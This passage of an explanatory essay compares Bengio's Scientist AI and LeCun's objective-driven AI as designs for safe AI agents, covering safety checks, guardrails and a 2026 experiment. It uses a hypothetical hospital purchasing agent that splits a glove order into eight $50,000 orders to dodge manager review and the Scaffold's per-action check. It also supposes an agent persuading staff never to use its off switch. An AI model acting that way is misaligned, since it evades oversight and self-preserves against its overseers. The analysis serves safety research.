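| **European Commission's code** | Lists long-term planning and forecasting | Lists power-seeking and resistance to goal changes | Lists it as a source of risk | Lists access to tools and human oversight | Lighter tests in development; full assessment before release |
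| **California's SB 53** | Not named | Covers evasion and deception | Covers serious crimes and cyberattacks without meaningful oversight | Not named | Covered for large developers |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Levels of instrumental reasoning | Covers undermining human control | Covers automated AI research | No separate threshold | Covers some large internal deployments |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Asks whether simulations are accurate | Not a main concern | Stricter rules closer to physical action | Depend on the setting | Focuses on deployment |
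| **Osogami** | A reason for the rule, but not measured | Not measured | Limits the number of actions | Requires a list of permitted actions | Focuses on deployment |

A threshold based on computation is the easiest to check before a model exists, and a company can't avoid it by training the model to behave well in tests. But it misses small models that plan and includes large models that do little planning. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, though they must reveal what a model can do before it causes harm. A limit on autonomous actions would work even if both failed to identify a dangerous agent, provided people could count the agent's actions reliably and understood what they were approving.

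Osogami presents his rule as an addition to limits on computation, and the two would work well together. Governments could use the amount of computation to decide which developers must report to them, and capability tests to decide how carefully each model needs handling. Osogami's limit on actions could apply to any agent with access to something important, including a small one that a hospital trained itself. The agent would be less useful to the hospital, because a person would have to interrupt other work to review routine orders. Osogami intends his rule to slow the spread of autonomy, and companies that compete on how long their agents can work alone would have a strong reason to oppose it.

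## Scientist AI and objective-driven AI, two designs meant to keep foresight safe

Regulators can limit an agent from outside, but developers may also be able to make its foresight less dangerous by design. Two of the best-known proposals come from Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, which would make predictions but have no goals of its own. LeCun's objective-driven AI would plan towards goals, but could choose only plans that satisfy its safety rules.

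### How Scientist AI answers a question

Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference system uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the hospital asks whether supplier B will close its depot this year. If theories with a combined probability of 70% make a closure 90% likely, and the remaining theories make it 10% likely, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%.

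Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he thinks people can get the benefits of AI without building agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most detailed account of the design so far. The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. An Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities as steps toward its answer.

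The first of two requirements meant to keep goals out of the Predictor concerns its training data. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded only as something somebody said. If a supplier claims on its website that it never misses a delivery, the data record that the supplier made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will teach the Predictor to explain what people write, including about their own ambitions, instead of imitating it. They specify what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

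The other requirement is "consequence-invariance", which means that training must not reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It can still forecast the effects of an action, or even of its own answer.

Separate code, the Scaffold, decides what to do with the predictions. Before it approves an action, it obtains two estimates from the Predictor: the probability p₁ of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, and the probability p₀ if it doesn't. It blocks the action if

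ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. With α = 0.5, it would block anything that multiplied the odds of harm by about 1.65 or more.

The Scaffold can apply the same test to an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

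### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the safety check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Their theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group.

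They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 risky messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example depends heavily on independence. If a single false belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", caused all 10,000 errors and 1% of Predictors held it, the share would be 1%.

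C is just as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because the training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. If R were 10⁻²⁰ but training multiplied the share by 10¹⁸, the bound would still be 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. The theorem therefore shows what has to be true for the design to be safe, but not whether it is true.

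The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, errors caused by too little data, or groups of interacting Predictors. Much of the design still has to be built. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

### How objective-driven AI chooses an action

LeCun described his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its main parts are:

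- **Perception**, which turns observations into an internal state.
- **A world model**, which predicts how that state will change after an action.
- **A cost module**, which scores predicted states, with lower scores being better. Designers fix part of it, and a trainable critic estimates costs further in the future.
- **An actor**, which searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
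- **Memory**, which stores past states and their costs.

A further module, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task. Like MuZero, the system chooses actions by searching through predicted futures. The main addition is a set of guardrails. In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) describes a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". If C is the cost of a predicted state s, and G is a safety cost with a limit d, the actor looks for actions that

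minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_H), subject to G ≤ d

In earlier slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning a language model makes harmful output less likely, while a guardrail is supposed to exclude every harmful plan, however well the plan would accomplish the task.

To work this way, a guardrail has to be a constraint rather than another cost. If skipping a manager's review only added 50 points to a plan's cost, the planner would skip it whenever that saved more than 50 points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also distinguish costs from constraints, and point out that a limit on the average cost can still allow rare disasters. Suppose a hospital limits the expected shortage of gloves to one day a year. A plan with a 1% chance of a 90-day shortage passes, because its expected shortage is only 0.9 days. A rule that capped the chance of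 a long shortage at 0.5% would exclude the plan, but only if the world model could estimate such small probabilities accurately.

### What LeCun's company has built

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the company had no product or research results of its own when it announced the funding. Nabla, a digital health company, is one of its early partners, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September 2026, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

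According to LeCun's slides, AMI's agents plan by searching with a world model. His 2026 research with collaborators is mostly about making such planning work, and much less about guardrails. It builds on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a type of world model that predicts a compact description of the next observation instead of every pixel. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version from Meta, completed 65% to 80% of tasks that required a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects.

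TuttoTech also describes H-JEPA, an October 2026 paper by LeCun, Rabbat and others. Its design stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become sub-goals for the next level down. This might help agents with long tasks, but the sub-goals are internal states that an overseer can't read without a decoder.

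Other work has improved the planning itself. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) reports a 46.2% success rate on long visual planning tasks, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPAs. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku have also studied how a world model can distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Their example, explained in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), is a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. They prove that a model trained only on what happened can't determine where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current. Their method infers the current's effect from the observed result. In four physics simulators, it raised the share of variation the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. After a shortage, a hospital could use a similar method to judge whether its agent had ordered badly or been unlucky.

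Other researchers have given the guardrails more attention. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) converts a JEPA's internal predictions into a robot's physical path, estimates which areas are unsafe, and allows for prediction error before accepting a plan. A purchasing agent could use the same principle by keeping its forecast spending $6,000 below its limit if its past forecasts had been within $6,000 of actual spending in 95% of weeks. This margin would be too small if future errors were larger, or if the planner tended to find the plans that the model misjudged most.

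### One glove order in both designs

The purchasing agent's September plan was to buy $400,000 of gloves in eight $50,000 orders so that no manager would review them. Suppose the designers of a Scientist AI system specify the harm as the hospital being unable to pay for an essential medicine this quarter. The chance of this is 2% if the agent buys no extra gloves, and each $50,000 order adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the quantity that the Scaffold compares with α.

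If the agent submits the whole plan, the log-odds rise by 2.4 and the chance of harm reaches about 18%. With α = 0.5, the Scaffold blocks the plan. But if the agent submits one order at a time, each raises the log-odds by only 0.3 from a baseline that already includes the previous orders. All eight would pass, and the agent would get around the safety check the same way it got around the manager.

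Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest a budget for the total risk. With a budget of 1, the Scaffold would allow three orders and block the fourth.

In LeCun's design, the guardrail applies during the search. Suppose it limits spending without a manager's review to $50,000 a week.

| Plan | Task cost | Spending without review | Result |
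|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $25,000 worth of gloves | 8 | $25,000 | Chosen |
| Ask a manager to approve $400,000 | 10 | $0 | Allowed, but costs more |
| Place eight orders of $50,000 | 3 | $400,000 | Excluded |

The agent never proposes the split order, even though that order has the lowest task cost. If the guardrail had limited each order to $50,000 instead, the agent would have proposed it. Both designs can stop this plan, but both fail if people check orders only one at a time.

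Blocking an order can also cause harm, for example when the wards are about to run out of gloves. Bengio and colleagues' comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe, and they acknowledge that an agent needs a different fallback when it isn't. An objective-driven agent has the same problem when no plan satisfies every guardrail. In either case, the hospital would need a fallback rule, such as calling a buyer.

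### Objections to Scientist AI

A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose nurses hoard gloves whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is 50% or more. The true chance is 90% if they hoard and 10% if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to give. If a high forecast instead led staff to order early and prevent the shortage, there might be no correct forecast.

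Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between consistent forecasts, using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. This answers the worry about hidden goals well, but the system still influences what the nurses do.

Training could also teach a Predictor to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Consequence-invariance removes the incentive, because the Predictor's score depends only on fixed data. But it also bars developers from choosing the version that proved most accurate in use, an obvious way for a company to compare products. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a Predictor's answers. An outside auditor would probably need access to the training process.

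A user can also turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could list 1,000 possible orders, use the Predictor to estimate the probability that each will keep the shelves full, and place the order with the highest probability. Combining the program's goal with the Predictor's foresight creates a planner with the same incentives as any other. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Scaffold can make the whole system an agent, and their guarantee doesn't cover this. They reply that the goal would then be in code that people can read. That helps a hospital that wants to be careful, but a malicious user could remove the safety check.

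To predict people accurately, the Predictor must also model their goals and plans, including how a dishonest supplier would deceive the hospital. Some researchers worry that a system with such detailed models of agents could start to behave like an agent itself. Bengio and colleagues answer that predicting a liar is different from lying, and that their labelling of the data separates the two. They also expect the Explainer to reveal hidden reasoning, since the statements it proposes affect the answer. But they concede that a Predictor might contain knowledge it can't express in words. The theorem doesn't settle whether such knowledge could support a hidden goal, which is an empirical question.

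Finally, the safety check may need to be as capable as the agent it supervises, as Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The article puts LawZero's initial funding at $30 million. That is about 3% of what AMI raised and far too little to match the largest AI companies. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls, so that one mistaken estimate would not be enough to let a harmful action through.

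### Objections to objective-driven AI

LeCun's guardrails protect people only from harms that designers have described correctly. Software can enforce a simple rule, such as a weekly spending limit, without relying on a model's judgment. But according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), it is unclear whether existing rules of this kind cover what companies need in practice. A rule such as "Don't deceive the manager" is much harder to write as a formula.

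Scientist AI also needs a description of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a description that held up under optimisation might by itself solve the alignment problem. They argue that their description can be imperfect because training never pushes the Predictor to find gaps in it. An objective-driven planner, by contrast, searches for the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying the guardrails, so it is likely to find any gap that would help it do so.

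The world model must also represent a harm for a guardrail to act on it. A JEPA is designed to leave out details that it can't predict, which makes planning faster. But its internal state, like MuZero's, may then lack a fact that matters for safety.

Even a good guardrail is vulnerable to a planner that exploits errors in its model, as discussed in connection with MuZero. A harmful plan will pass the guardrail if the model wrongly predicts that the plan is safe, although error margins make this less likely.

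A guardrail also leaves the planner's incentives in place. A rule against touching the off switch would stop the far-sighted agent described earlier from removing it. But the rule would still allow the agent to persuade the staff never to use the switch, which might serve its goals almost as well.

Some agents could bypass the guardrails by acting without planning. The model in *LeWAM* can evaluate possible actions with its world model or, more quickly, act directly from a learned policy. A guardrail that operates only in the planner wouldn't apply to the policy's actions, so the designers would have to add a second check.

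LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which takes careful engineering that improves over time. On this view, designers would discover the gap in the $50,000 limit and replace the limit with a weekly total. This approach is reasonable for mistakes that a hospital can survive and learn from, but much weaker for an irreversible loss of control, after which nobody could correct the next version.

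### Where Bengio and LeCun disagree

The two designs are more alike than their proponents' public positions suggest, since both use an explicit world model and check the predicted consequences of an action before it happens. They could also be combined. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to contain an agent, so a hospital, for example, could have a Scientist AI check the plans of an objective-driven purchasing agent.

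LeCun disagrees with Bengio and colleagues about whether a system that plans towards goals can be made safe by design. LeCun thinks it can, if every plan has to satisfy the guardrails. Bengio and colleagues think that pursuing almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain power, and that the system may learn goals nobody specified, so they want the most capable component to have no preferences about what happens.

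Bengio and LeCun also disagree about the urgency. LeCun doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, as he explains in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Both designs share the idea that checking predicted consequences makes agents safer, and the closest experiment so far gives it mixed support. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agents acted without forecasts. In another, a language model predicted each action's consequences, and the agent had to revise any action that looked unsafe.

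| Agent | Office work, safety score without → with check | Household tasks completed safely, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer at office work, but only one of them safer at household tasks. With the check, the agents also processed about six times as much text in office work and three times as much in household tasks. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, some of the safety gains remained, so the agents may have benefited partly from having to reconsider. Forecasts of risk also became less reliable further into the future, where a long-term planner would need them most.

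These results show that adding foresight to a safety check is not enough to make the check work. They don't refute either design, because the forecasts came from ordinary language models without Scientist AI's special training, and the agents didn't search for plans in the way LeCun proposes.

A more direct test could use a simulated hospital in which researchers know the true result of every plan. They would train two predictors of the same size on the same records. One would learn only from the records, as Bengio proposes. The other would also receive a reward whenever the hospital saved money by following its advice. Each would serve as the safety check for the same purchasing planner, which would search through 10, 1,000 or 100,000 plans. The researchers would count the harmful plans that passed, then repeat the test with scrambled forecasts to check that the forecasts' content mattered.

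If the rewarded predictor let through more harmful plans, especially profitable ones, that would support Bengio's claim that a stake in the outcome corrupts predictions. If both checks stayed reliable even in the largest searches, LeCun's confidence in guardrails would look more justified. If both became less reliable as the search grew, keeping goals out of the predictor would not be enough to keep its safety check reliable under extensive search.

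Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to test their theorem. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by accuracy, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.
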